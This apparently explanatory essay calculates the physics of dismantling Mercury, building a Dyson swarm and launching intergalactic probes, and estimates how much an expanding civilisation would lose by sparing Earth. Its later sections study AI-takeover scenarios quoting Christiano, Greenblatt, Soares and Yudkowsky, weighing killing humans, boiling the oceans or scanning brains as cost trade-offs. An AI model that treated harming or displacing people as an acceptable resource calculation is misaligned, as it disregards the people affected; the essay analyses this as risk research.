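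The preprint gives little detail about the launcher's size. Even a coilgun as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun would have to accelerate a fusion probe at about 40,000 times Earth's gravity. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that lasers might be the best way both to launch the probes and to slow them down. He also mentioned magnetic sails, which are superconducting loops that brake against the thin gas between the stars. He cited an estimate that one could slow a probe from 99 per cent of light speed in about two centuries, without rocket fuel.

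### Fuel and dust

The preprint names rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as its two weakest points. Rocket efficiency matters so much because the probe's mass, including fuel, depends exponentially on its exhaust speed. If the fusion rocket releases half as much energy from its fuel, the probe grows from about 14 tonnes to 3,000, and the launch takes around 50 days instead of six hours. If the exhaust speed halves, the launch takes almost three centuries.

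Sandberg told Muehlhauser that taking 15 years instead of six hours would be "practically irrelevant", but he thought inefficiency becomes serious with heavy replicators. With 500-tonne replicators and fusion 45 per cent less efficient, he said, the launch would take a billion years. The preprint's formula gives a similar figure, about half a billion years, if the exhaust speed falls by 45 per cent, but about a million years if the energy released falls by that much.

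A delay of a billion years would lose a fifth of the affectable universe, but a civilisation would hardly need to wait that long. According to the preprint, aiming at clusters or superclusters and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

Dust threatens the range of the probes more than their timetable. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain about a hundredth of a millimetre across hits with the energy of a grenade, which is as much as the preprint thinks a probe could survive. Its remedy is to send spares. To get one probe through on average, the number needed is

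*R* = exp(*d*/*d*₀),

where *d* is the distance and *d*₀ is about 3.9 billion light years at the assumed dust density. For the farthest targets, this comes to 31 probes, and the preprint allows 40.

If the dust were ten times denser, *d*₀ would be ten times shorter, and 40 probes per galaxy would be enough only out to about 1.4 billion light years, a region with roughly a thousandth of the volume. Sending more probes would help little, because the number needed rises exponentially with distance. The preprint says that even leaving the Local Group would become problematic, although its own formula gives a less pessimistic result. Sandberg later told Muehlhauser that probes could still cross the local supercluster, which is about 110 million light years wide, through dust 36 times denser than he and Armstrong had assumed.

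Dust inside the Milky Way is a worse obstacle, since it can be millions of times denser than dust between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching directly from the Sun may not be feasible, and suggest staging points a few kiloparsecs outside the galaxy. Three kiloparsecs is almost 10,000 light years, so the first craft would need nearly 10,000 years to get there. Most of that journey would be progress toward galaxies in the same direction, but a detour for craft headed to the other side. A delay of 10,000 years would put one part in 550,000 of the affectable universe out of reach, which is a very small loss, though the delay is far longer than the 31 years spent on Mercury. Sandberg mentioned an informal, unpublished analysis suggesting that good shielding could make travel within the galaxy safe enough.

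### The surface would overheat

The most damaging objection to the Mercury plan is waste heat. The loop beams more and more power to the planet, but only a tenth of it goes into lifting material. Most of the rest becomes heat, and Mercury is small, so it has little surface to radiate that heat from.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates how hot the surface would become if it received the Sun's whole output. A surface of area *A* at temperature *T* radiates a power of

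*P* = *σAT*⁴,

where *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. For Mercury, the answer is about 97,000 kelvin. The material with the highest melting point that the essay could find, tantalum hafnium carbide, melts at around 4,000 kelvin.

Mercury wouldn't get quite that hot under the preprint's plan. In the rebuilt loop, only about half a per cent of the collectors are in place when the last of Mercury leaves, because the rest of the material is still being processed. Those collectors deliver about 6 × 10²³ watts, enough to heat Mercury's original surface to around 19,000 kelvin. The objection holds because that is still more than three times as hot as the Sun's surface.

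The remedy is to beam down less power and work more slowly. As the planet shrinks, it has less surface to radiate heat from, but each remaining kilogram takes less energy to lift. For a planet of uniform density these effects cancel out, so at a fixed temperature the machines lift the same mass every year. The table shows how long the whole job would take if half the power went into lifting, which is the essay's generous assumption, and if only a tenth did, which is the preprint's figure.

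| Surface temperature | What happens there | Years, half the power lifting | Years, a tenth lifting | Relative loss, a tenth lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K | best known heat-resistant material melts | 90 | 780 | 1 part in 7 million |
| 3,000 K | iron and rock boil | 280 | 2,500 | 1 part in 2.2 million |
| 2,000 K | iron and rock melt | 1,400 | 12,500 | 1 part in 440,000 |
| 1,000 K | most of the surface stays solid | 22,000 | 200,000 | 1 part in 27,000 |

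The essay considers several ways around the heat problem. Storing the heat inside the planet doesn't help, since at full solar power all of Mercury would melt within hours. Letting the planet boil away seems more promising, because at 97,000 kelvin an average iron atom moves faster than Mercury's escape velocity, but the vapour would then have to be collected. The machines could also mine asteroids once Mercury reached its limit. Many small bodies shed heat more easily than one planet because they have far more surface for their mass, but the whole asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass.

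A comment under the script by Rational Animations makes the stronger claim that everything on Mercury's surface would melt at 2 × 10¹⁸ watts. This is a miscalculation, because at that power the surface would settle at about 830 kelvin, too cool to melt aluminium. The comment also says that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics, because focused sunlight can't make a target hotter than the Sun. That limit applies to mirrors and lenses, but not to collectors that turn sunlight into electricity, shed their waste heat in space and transmit the remaining energy as microwaves or laser light.

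### Lighter collectors

Sandberg has since moved away from using Mercury. He accepts that waste heat could slow concentrated mining, and he now prefers collectors of very thin foil that the pressure of sunlight holds up against the Sun's gravity. These need so much less material that he would use only the largest asteroids.

The figures support his claim. Sunlight can hold up a perfect mirror against the Sun's gravity only if the mirror weighs no more than about 1.5 grams per square metre, some 2,600 times lighter than the preprint's allowance. Enough of this foil to cover a whole sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance would have a mass of about 6 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, and the engines and transmitters would add to that. The foil alone would be under 3 per cent of the mass of the asteroid belt, which *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* gives as 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms.

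He has also come to favour heat engines over solar cells, because they can use the whole spectrum of sunlight. Another advantage is that they don't need rare materials. When he and Armstrong checked whether a shortage of some element could stop the project, they considered a version he described to Muehlhauser as "steampunk", in which iron mirrors heat boilers that drive turbines.

### Launching from an unfinished swarm

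Even if the collectors were heavy and Mercury overheated, the probes could leave almost on time, because the launch doesn't need a complete swarm. A swarm covering a hundredth of the sphere would supply enough energy for the fusion launch in 25 days, and one covering a thousandth would take 250 days.

If the machines in the rebuilt loop keep Mercury's surface at or below 2,000 kelvin, they reach that limit after about 26 years, with less than a ten-thousandth of the planet lifted. The swarm keeps growing, but using more power on Mercury would push the surface past the limit, so the surplus can go to the launchers. If the launchers are ready, the last of the 1.5 billion fusion probes leaves about 34 years after the start. With no heat limit and mining stopped at the best moment, it would leave after about 33 years.

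Overheating would stretch the dismantling of Mercury to 12,500 years but delay the launch by only about a year. With the surface limited to 1,000 kelvin, the last probe leaves after about 44 years. The extra eleven years reduce the affectable universe by one part in 500 million.

This works only if the probes are light. With 500-tonne replicators, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years even with a complete swarm, so the civilisation could use every collector it could build. It would also wait thousands of years whatever it did to Mercury, and would lose a few parts in a million of the resources it could otherwise reach.

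## Whether taking apart or overheating Earth would save time

Mining Mercury slowly enough to keep it solid hardly delays the launch. But industry would begin on Earth, and a civilisation in a hurry might keep using Earth for as long as that helped. It could mine the planet itself, burn its biomass, or let its factories grow until their waste heat made the surface uninhabitable.

### Earth as building material

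Taking Earth apart against its own gravity requires about 2.5 × 10³² joules. The Sun emits that much in seven and a half days, about thirty times the sunlight that the six-hour launch uses. So dismantling Earth would speed the launch only if the civilisation ran short of material, and other bodies can supply material for less energy. The figures below are calculated from each body's mass and radius.

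| Body | Mass compared with Earth | Energy to lift a kilogram off the surface | Solar output needed to take the whole body apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.2% | 2.8 megajoules | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 5.5% | 9 megajoules | 1.3 hours |
| Mars | 11% | 13 megajoules | 3.5 hours |
| Venus | 82% | 54 megajoules | about 5 days |
| Earth | 100% | 63 megajoules | 7.5 days |

Waste heat makes Earth look worse still. As on Mercury, the miners can work only as fast as the surface sheds heat. If they hold it at a temperature *T* and half of their power goes into lifting, the mass they can lift each second is

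4π*R*²*σT*⁴ ÷ (*GM*/*R*) = 3*σT*⁴/(*Gρ*),

where *M* is the planet's mass, *R* its radius, *ρ* its density, *G* the gravitational constant and *σ* the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The radius cancels out. At a given temperature, a big planet yields no more material per year than a small one of the same density, and a less dense body yields more. Earth is the densest planet in the solar system. The Moon would yield about 1.6 times as much material per year, for less than a twentieth of the energy per kilogram.

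Earth has eighteen times the mass of Mercury, so it would take about eighteen times as long to dismantle at the same temperature. If a tenth of the power went into lifting material and the surface were at 2,000 kelvin, dismantling Earth would take roughly 225,000 years.

A shortage of material seems unlikely anyway. The collectors in the Mercury plan use half of Mercury, and foil collectors would need only a small part of the asteroid belt. Even a fleet carrying 500-tonne replicators, the heaviest case Armstrong and Sandberg consider, would have about a thousandth of Mercury's mass.

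A civilisation that left Earth intact forever would also lose the use of its matter, but that loss is tiny. Earth has three millionths of the Sun's mass, and the affectable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars. The loss is about the same share of everything within reach as the civilisation would lose by delaying the launch by a billionth of a second.

### Living matter as fuel

Nate Soares, who wrote *But why would the AI kill us?*, says that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. He adds that he is quoting the figure from memory and hasn't done the calculation for years.

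Soares's figure is easy to check roughly. A commonly used estimate puts the carbon in all living things at about 550 billion tonnes, most of it in land plants. That corresponds to about 1,100 billion tonnes of dry matter, which at 19 megajoules per kilogram would release 2.1 × 10²² joules. Spread over the whole planet, this is 41 megajoules per square metre, or two and a half days of average sunlight at ground level. Spread over the land alone, where nearly all the living matter is, it is 140 megajoules per square metre, or almost nine days. So Soares's figure is about right for an average piece of land, about four times too high for the planet as a whole, and much too low for a dense forest.

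The total, 2.1 × 10²² joules, is still very small compared with the output of the Sun, which emits that much energy in 55 microseconds. Burning the biosphere could matter only much earlier, while industry still ran on roughly today's energy supply. At the present rate of use, the energy released would last humanity about thirty years.

That fuel might make a young industry grow only modestly faster. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, a forum post on how fast an economy run by machines could expand, models a fully automated economy using present-day methods. In this model, making all energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, so output doubles every five and a half months instead of every seven. The gain is limited because the economy still has to make its machine tools and steel.

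If living matter supplied this free energy to an automated economy that started with today's energy use, the energy would run out after about 2.6 years, and the economy would be nine or ten months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That is a generous upper limit, since machines would have to cut, dry, haul and burn the material. Coal and gas are easier to use and more plentiful, so a civilisation willing to burn every forest for speed would presumably burn coal first. The same post lists about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon in fossil fuel reserves and at least 7,500 billion in the wider resource.

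Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares in the comments, grants that harvesting the biosphere would allow slightly faster development. He calls the gain a "rounding error" compared with what a civilisation saves by not having to keep Earth livable while its industry grows.

### How much heat Earth can take

Christiano thinks this industrial damage is a much more important danger to people than the Dyson swarm, and a more plausible one. The limit is again waste heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space, as the physicist Tom Murphy explains on his blog, Do the Math. DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses the same constraint on AI data centres under the name "the Kelvin Limit". Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, argue that waste heat would cap the size of the world economy even after carbon emissions had stopped.

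Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive a formula for the warming. A planet's temperature settles where the heat it radiates equals the heat it receives, and radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. If industry adds a fraction *q* to the sunlight that Earth absorbs, then

Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + *q*)^(1/4) − 1].

When *q* is 1 per cent, the bracket is about 0.25 per cent. The warming is then 0.7 kelvin if *T*₀ is 288 kelvin, the average temperature at Earth's surface, or 0.6 kelvin if *T*₀ is 255 kelvin, the temperature at which Earth radiates to space.

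Balbi and Lingam put humanity's current power use at about 20 terawatts. Averaged over Earth's surface, that is 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 238 watts per square metre of absorbed sunlight. The next table applies their formula to repeated doublings of the 20 terawatts, with *T*₀ at 288 kelvin. A petawatt is a thousand terawatts.

| Doublings from today | Power use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
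|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 terawatts | 0.02% | 0.01 K |
| 6 | 1.3 petawatts | 1% | 0.8 K |
| 8 | 5 petawatts | 4% | 3 K |
| 10 | 21 petawatts | 17% | 12 K |
| 12 | 84 petawatts | 69% | 40 K |
| 13 | 168 petawatts | 138% | 70 K |

Between the twelfth and thirteenth doublings, industry gives off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. Soon after the thirteenth, the average surface temperature reaches the boiling point of water.

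The formula probably understates the warming, because it holds the atmosphere fixed. Warmer air carries more water vapour, which traps more heat. For industrial regions releasing 1.2 watts per square metre, Balbi and Lingam cite a climate simulation that gives 0.44 to 0.54 kelvin of warming, while the low end of their own estimate is 0.36 kelvin. An extra 1 per cent of heat is 2.4 watts per square metre, slightly less than the 2.7 they give for today's human-made greenhouse effect. Adding it would roughly double that effect, which would be unpleasant but far from enough to boil the oceans.

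Most of the sunlight that solar panels on the ground use would have warmed the ground anyway, so the panels add heat only by absorbing light that the surface used to reflect. If panels that reflect 10 per cent of sunlight replace ground that reflects 30 per cent, the extra heat is 22 per cent of the power the panels absorb. A panel that turns a fifth of the incoming light into electricity therefore adds about as much heat as it supplies in electricity, so the improvement on nuclear power is smaller than the 22 per cent figure suggests.

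Land would run out before heat became the main problem, and people would lose their farmland well before then. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* estimates that covering all land with solar panels would yield about 6 petawatts, eight doublings from today.

### How soon industry could get there

At past growth rates, energy use would take centuries to reach the heat limit. According to a UC San Diego article, Murphy calculates that if energy use keeps growing tenfold each century, in about 400 years it will exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth. Balbi and Lingam find that growth of about 1 per cent a year would end habitable conditions within roughly a thousand years.

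Machines that build more machines could shorten this a great deal. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to estimate how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work and the economy reinvested its output. With 2017 production methods, physical output would double about once a year, or closer to once every two years without fossil fuels.

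He expects a slow start, because today's economy has few robots and few spare machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If it then doubled every year, the sixth doubling would come about ten years after the start.

Better technology might make growth much faster. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* describes a solar grid designed to be copied quickly. Its panels last one year instead of twenty-five, so they need far less material. The shortest calculated doubling time is between about ten days and a month, which accounts for the factories, construction lags and up to twelve days of transport at each step.

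That bound covers only energy production, and the post says that robots and computer chips might limit the economy more. It also assumes technology that nobody has yet deployed at scale, notably solar panels that use crystals called perovskites. Still, if industry doubled its energy use every month, it would go from today's level to the 1 per cent level in six months.

### A model of the delay

Neither Christiano nor Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, gives a calculation for his estimate of how much would be lost by sparing Earth. A simple model shows what such an estimate depends on.

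Human energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. The first six doublings could happen on Earth with less than a kelvin of direct warming, but the next seven would bring the surface close to the boiling point of water. The remaining thirty or so would have to happen in space regardless of what anyone decides about Earth, because machines on Earth would melt. If Earth had to radiate the Sun's whole output, its surface would reach about 60,000 kelvin, ten times as hot as the Sun's surface.

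So sparing Earth moves about seven doublings into space. It costs time only if industry doubles more slowly there:

delay = doublings moved off Earth × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth).

If industry doubles every month on Earth and every six weeks in space, each doubling takes half a month longer in space, so seven doublings take three and a half months longer. At a loss of one part in 5.5 billion a year, that delay loses about one part in 19 billion, or on average slightly less than one galaxy.

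Nobody knows whether industry would double faster in space or on Earth. A factory in space has no air or water to cool it, and its supplies may come from far away. But it gets sunlight without nights or clouds, and its equipment doesn't have to withstand weather. If industry doubled faster in space, staying on Earth would save no time.

The rows of the table use different assumptions. Most take the doubling time in space to be 50% longer than on Earth, which is only a guess. The fifth row uses the 8.5-month doubling time from the rebuilt Mercury plan. The last row estimates the delay from leaving fossil fuels in the ground, using Binder's doubling times and assuming that reserves would otherwise power about five doublings.

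| Case | Doublings affected | Fast doubling time | Slow doubling time | Delay | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day methods | 7 | 1 year | 18 months | 3.5 years | 1 part in 1.6 billion |
| Fast solar industry, slower end | 7 | 1 month | 6 weeks | 3.5 months | 1 part in 19 billion |
| Fast solar industry, faster end | 7 | 10 days | 15 days | 5 weeks | 1 part in 57 billion |
| Extremely fast machines | 7 | 1 day | 36 hours | 3.5 days | 1 part in 570 billion |
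| Space industry lags far behind | 7 | 1 month | 8.5 months | 4.4 years | 1 part in 1.3 billion |
| No fossil fuels, present-day methods | 5 | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 1 part in 1.1 billion |

Faster growth reduces the time lost by sparing Earth, because each doubling takes less time in both places. This holds even though faster growth also makes the danger to Earth more sudden. The fossil fuel row has the longest delay, but that depends on the economy still using present-day methods after several doublings. Binder expects better technology to replace them by then.

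The count of seven doublings could be too high or too low. Machines that worked on a surface at 1,000 kelvin could allow about fourteen doublings beyond the 1 per cent level, which would double every delay in the table except the last. But the power plants, electronics and robots would have to run red hot, and would presumably take longer to build.

A solar industry would lose fewer than seven doublings. At 1.2 petawatts, its panels would already cover a fifth of the land, and covering the rest would allow only 2.3 more. In the worked example, leaving that land alone adds five weeks. Further growth on Earth would require nuclear power, and *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* describes fission and fusion as poor candidates for rapid growth because large plants take so long to build.

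Fast growth also makes a brief overshoot less harmful, because the oceans take time to warm. If industry doubled every month until its heat reached a tenth of absorbed sunlight and then shut down, it would have released about 5 × 10²² joules. That heat, mixed evenly into the top 70 metres of the ocean, would warm the water by roughly half a kelvin. Land would warm more, especially near the factories. But if the industry did leave on time, it could use three of the seven doublings without ruining the planet.

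The model's weakest assumption is that industry in space is already as large as Earth's when Earth reaches its limit. If space had only a thousandth of Earth's capacity at that point, it would need ten doublings to catch up, which would take about fourteen months at six weeks each. Not all of that delay would come from sparing Earth, because a civilisation that overheated the planet would also have to build up its space industry eventually. Earth's factories could also help by making equipment for space instead of copies of themselves. Still, a late start could easily cause more delay than the difference in doubling times, and it's the part of the delay that planning ahead would most reduce.

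### Two estimates

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow development by "more like a month than a year", but says the delay depends a lot on how fast AI takes off. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, have tended to expect a very abrupt takeoff. Christiano thinks the delay would be hours or days on the views he associates with the institute, though he finds those views implausible.

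Greenblatt considers a narrower goal, keeping people physically alive. He thinks this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI systems would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, mostly because of the delay.

These numbers are consistent, since it would take a delay of five and a half years to lose a billionth of the resources. Christiano's range for what an AI system could gain by killing humans is between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, which corresponds to delays of between five and a half years and two days.

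In the model, if all seven doublings have to move to space, the delay is a month or less only when the doubling times on Earth and in space differ by no more than about four days. That is plausible if industry doubles every week or two, but not with anything like present-day methods, which would give a delay of years. So both writers seem to assume either fast growth or a space industry that starts early. Their conclusion about resources is better supported than their guess about time, because every delay in the table would lose less than a billionth of the resources.

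Greenblatt also distinguishes between sparing Earth and sparing people. A civilisation could boil the oceans while keeping humans in shelters, which he thinks would be cheaper than preserving the planet. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would be cheaper again, perhaps a trillionth of resources, or two days' delay. He still expects preserving Earth to cost less than a billionth. The cheap options matter because someone with only a faint concern for humans might choose them, and many people would not count a scan as survival. (Greenblatt doesn't either, if the person would object to it on reflection.)

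### The first industry to leave

Companies have begun to plan one kind of space industry, the orbital data centre, and Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) surveys their plans. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, which would put its AI chips on satellites in near-constant sunlight, and IBM reports that test launches could come as early as 2027. In early 2026, SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million data centre satellites. A few small systems are already in orbit, including a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying a single Nvidia chip and twelve satellites of a Chinese constellation.

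The main attraction of space is energy. Forethought estimates that a solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. The main obstacle is launch cost, which Forethought puts at about $1,500 a kilogram today. Space solar power would match the cost of off-grid solar power on Earth at around $250 a kilogram, and whole data centres in space would become competitive at around $100. Reaching either price depends on SpaceX making its Starship rocket reusable.

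Cooling in space is a smaller problem than people often assume, which is encouraging for heavier industry too. A white panel at 20°C, radiating from both sides, sheds about 630 watts per square metre after allowing for the sunlight it absorbs. Forethought calculates that lightweight radiators could shed at least 170 watts per kilogram, compared with 13 for those on the International Space Station, though nobody has flown such radiators at the necessary scale. Repairs are harder, because no technician could replace dead chips. At the failure rate Forethought assumes, an orbital data centre would lose about 38 per cent of its computing capacity in five years.

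Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI in two or three years. Forethought doubts this and expects orbital data centres to remain a negligible share of computing before 2030, though they could account for much of what companies build in the 2030s. Its fast scenario has up to 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030, and its slow one about 4 gigawatts during 2031. BCG, a consultancy, is less optimistic. It estimates that orbital data centres now cost two and a half to three times as much as those on the ground, and thinks they are unlikely to compete on cost even after realistic improvements. Forethought's forecast assumes no transformative AI, so it is of little use for predicting how fast automated factories would work.

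Even in the fast scenario, the satellites would generate only about half a per cent as much power as humanity uses now. More importantly, factories on Earth would make every panel and chip, and rockets would carry them up. For space industry to grow by itself, machines would have to mine and manufacture on the Moon, asteroids or Mercury, and nobody has demonstrated that.

Launching equipment from Earth could give it a large start, though. Suppose industry on Earth stopped growing at the 1 per cent heat level and spent a fifth of its power on launches that were 10 per cent efficient. It could lift about 12 billion tonnes a year clear of Earth's gravity. If all of that were solar arrays like those on Starlink satellites, which Forethought rates at about 90 watts per kilogram, one year's launches would supply 1.1 petawatts, nearly as much power as all of Earth's industry was using.

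That is about 8,000 times the mass that Forethought's fast scenario launches in 2028. Launching that much would take thirteen doublings of capacity and probably something other than chemical rockets, since it would require some 80 million Starship flights a year. If industry doubled once a year, there would be time to develop alternatives before the heat became serious. If it doubled every month, Earth would reach the limit six months after the boom began, so the launchers would have to be nearly ready at the start.

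## What a swarm around the Sun would do to Earth's sunlight

Moving industry into space spares Earth its waste heat, but a Dyson swarm would then compete with Earth for sunlight. Earth needs very little of it. It is a disc of radius *R* = 6,371 km at a distance *D* = 150 million km, so its share of the Sun's output is

π*R*² ÷ 4π*D*² = *R*²/(4*D*²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, uses the same fraction and likens it to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. The share is tiny, but a swarm at Mercury's distance lies between Earth and the Sun and would block it by default.

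### How the light would fade

If the collectors are spread evenly, Earth loses the same share of its sunlight as the share of the sphere they cover. *Welfare Biology and AI*, a 2026 forum post on what advanced AI might mean for wild animals, describes the result for the Mercury plan. Earth's sunlight hardly changes for 27 years, falls by a few per cent in the 28th, and mostly disappears in the last two or three. The pattern is right, but the dates are about five years too early, because the post treats the swarm as finished when the last of Mercury leaves. The rebuilt Mercury loop gives these figures:

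| Time before the swarm is complete | Share of Earth's direct sunlight blocked |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5% |
| 3 years | 3% |
| 2 years | 9% |
| 1 year | 25% |
| 6 months | 43% |
| 1 month | 78% |
| None | 100% |

Launching the probes requires almost no dimming of Earth's sunlight. If the machines keep Mercury's surface at or below 2,000 kelvin, the last fusion probe leaves when the swarm covers about 0.03 per cent of the sphere around the Sun. Sunlight already varies by about 0.1 per cent over the sunspot cycle, so people on Earth would not notice. Sunlight would dim seriously only if the civilisation kept building the swarm after its probes had left.

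A finished swarm might also let some light through. The forum question *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* asks how badly off Earth would be if an AI system left it alone but enclosed the Sun. The answer depends partly on how much the collectors overlap, since those on independent orbits sometimes pass in front of each other. If their total area equals that of the sphere and their positions are random, 1/*e* of the light, or 37 per cent, gets past them. Doubling the area cuts this to 14 per cent, and tripling it to 5. Thin film would let the builders make many more layers from the same amount of material, so a civilisation that wanted nearly all the light could capture it.

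### Would Earth freeze?

Like Soares, *Welfare Biology and AI* predicts that Earth would freeze once a swarm enclosed the Sun, the surface within months and the oceans over centuries, as the planet cooled towards the temperature of empty space. Both predictions are based only on direct sunlight. But the post also assumes that two-thirds of the captured energy becomes waste heat, which the swarm would have to radiate away.

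Jason Wright's review *Dyson Spheres* sets out the energy budget. With every term a share of the star's output,

*α* + *ε* = *γ* + *ν*.

Here *α* is the starlight the swarm absorbs, *ε* is any power it generates by other means, *γ* is what it radiates as heat, and *ν* is what leaves in other forms, such as laser beams or launched mass. Wright leaves out stored energy because, over long periods, no store could hold more than a tiny part of a star's output. A swarm that absorbs all the starlight and generates no other power has *γ* = 1 − *ν*. If it uses all its energy for computing, *ν* is zero, and the Sun's whole output still leaves the swarm as infrared. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026), a study of complete swarms around small stars, also finds that the swarms' total luminosity equals the star's.

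A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would settle at about 630 kelvin, which is too cool to glow visibly. From Earth it would look like a black disc 46 degrees across, and its warmth would be easy to feel. If it radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive a fraction *γ* of the power it receives now. Suppose Earth absorbs all of that infrared. Its average temperature would then be roughly

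*T* = 278 K × *γ*^(1/4).

| What happens to the captured energy | Share radiated as heat | Average temperature of Earth |
|---|---|---|
| All used near the swarm, for example in computers | 100% | 5°C |
| A sixth leaves with the probes, as during the fusion launch | 83% | −7°C |
| A third leaves in beams | 67% | −22°C |
| Two-thirds leave in beams | 33% | −62°C |
| All leaves in other forms or in other directions | 0% | −238°C |

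The temperature in the last row is not quite absolute zero because Earth's interior leaks a little heat. The second row would hardly matter with light probes, because the launch would last six hours and Earth would barely start to cool. With 500-tonne replicators, the launch would last long enough for Earth to cool fully.

Today's average is 15°C, so even the warmest case is ten degrees colder. Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight it receives but would reflect very little of the swarm's infrared, so it would absorb a larger share of the energy. However, it would lose most of its greenhouse warming. Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, and greenhouse gases then slow the heat's escape, but those gases would absorb much of the swarm's infrared high up, before it reached the ground. The formula assumes no greenhouse warming at all, so its estimates are probably somewhat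 too cold. Spreading ice normally makes a cold spell colder by reflecting sunlight, but this effect would be weaker under the swarm because ice absorbs infrared almost completely.

So enclosing the Sun could produce Soares's frozen Earth, but only if the swarm kept sending a large part of its energy out of the solar system or radiated its heat away from Earth. The swarm could do the latter by accident. In the Mercury plan, much of the waste heat would come from the engines at the mirrors' focal points, and its direction would depend on which way their radiators faced. Earth could also freeze if the civilisation took the Sun apart, because much of the energy would go into lifting the Sun's matter, and eventually there would be no Sun.

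Plants would die in every case in the table. They need light with wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres, and a surface at 630 kelvin radiates less than a ten-billionth of its energy at wavelengths of 700 nanometres or shorter. A complete swarm that used all its energy locally would therefore leave Earth dark and chilly, with mostly unfrozen oceans and no photosynthesis. The random swarm that lets 37 per cent of the sunlight through would do much less harm. If two-thirds of the energy it captured left as heat, Earth would absorb about as much energy in total as it does now, and many plants could live on the remaining sunlight.

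### The size of a gap

The obvious way to spare Earth is to leave a hole in the swarm. Yudkowsky calculates that the swarm would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy, the same as the fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth. *Welfare Biology and AI* gives a loss of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a hole that follows Earth around its orbit, and 4 × 10⁻⁵ for a belt left permanently empty.

These figures treat the Sun as a point. But the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so a hole sized for a point would show only a speck of its surface. Earth would get about 1/30,000 of its normal daylight, which is roughly 13 times as bright as a full Moon. A belt sized the same way would show a thin strip across the Sun and still let through less than 1 per cent of normal daylight.

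For full daylight, every place on the sunlit side of Earth must be able to see the whole solar disc. The lines of sight from Earth to the Sun's edge form a cone, and the hole must be as wide as the cone where it crosses the swarm. At a distance *r* from the Sun, the radius of the hole is

*h* = *R*☉ × (*D* − *r*)/*D* + *R* × *r*/*D*,

where *R*☉ is the radius of the Sun. At Mercury's distance *h* is about 429,000 km, nearly all of it from the first term. The hole takes up *h*²/(4*r*²) of the sphere, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. A belt of the same width all the way round takes up *h*/*r*, or 0.74 per cent.

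Only one part in 30,000 of the light coming through the hole would hit Earth. Collectors farther out could catch most of the rest. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore a lower limit on the sunlight lost, which a civilisation could approach by building a second layer, but a simple hole would lose much more.

The next table applies the single-layer figures to the fusion launch, assuming that the swarm is otherwise complete and that the launch takes longer in proportion to the light given up.

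| Gap | Share of the sphere | Added to the six-hour launch | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that follows Earth | 0.0014% | 0.3 seconds | 1 part in 590 quadrillion |
| Permanent belt | 0.74% | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 1 part in 1.1 quadrillion |

With 500-tonne replicators, the patch would add 57 days and the belt about 85 years. Even an 85-year delay would lose only one part in 65 million of the affectable universe. A swarm that launched its probes while 99.97 per cent of the sphere was still empty would lose practically nothing, because its collectors could use other parts of the sphere.

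### Keeping the gap open

The post says that collectors outside the belt could be passive mirrors, but it overlooks that a freely orbiting collector can't stay outside the belt. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so the collector crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice a lap.

A permanent belt would suit collectors that don't orbit, such as the thin foils Sandberg now prefers. According to *Dyson Spheres*, the pressure of sunlight would hold up a light-absorbing sheet against the Sun's gravity if the sheet weighed 0.8 grams per square metre, about half the limit for a perfect mirror.

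The moving patch works better for heavier collectors. The post suggests fitting them with ion thrusters so they can avoid it, but warns that this would add mass and construction time. A flat mirror could instead turn edge-on while it crossed the patch. A collector on a randomly chosen orbit would cross about once every thirty years, and at Mercury's orbital speed an average crossing takes about four hours. Turning for these crossings would add little work, because the mirror already has to keep itself pointed at the Sun.

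### Daylight and waste heat together

A gap in the swarm would let Earth's normal sunlight through, but the black disc around the gap would add nearly as much power again as infrared. If between two-thirds and all of the captured energy left as heat, a simple balance gives 30 to 60 kelvin of warming, depending partly on how much of the infrared the atmosphere absorbs on the way down. Extra water vapour in the warmer air would add to this. A gap alone would therefore leave most of Earth uninhabitable, which neither Yudkowsky's essay nor the forum post takes into account.

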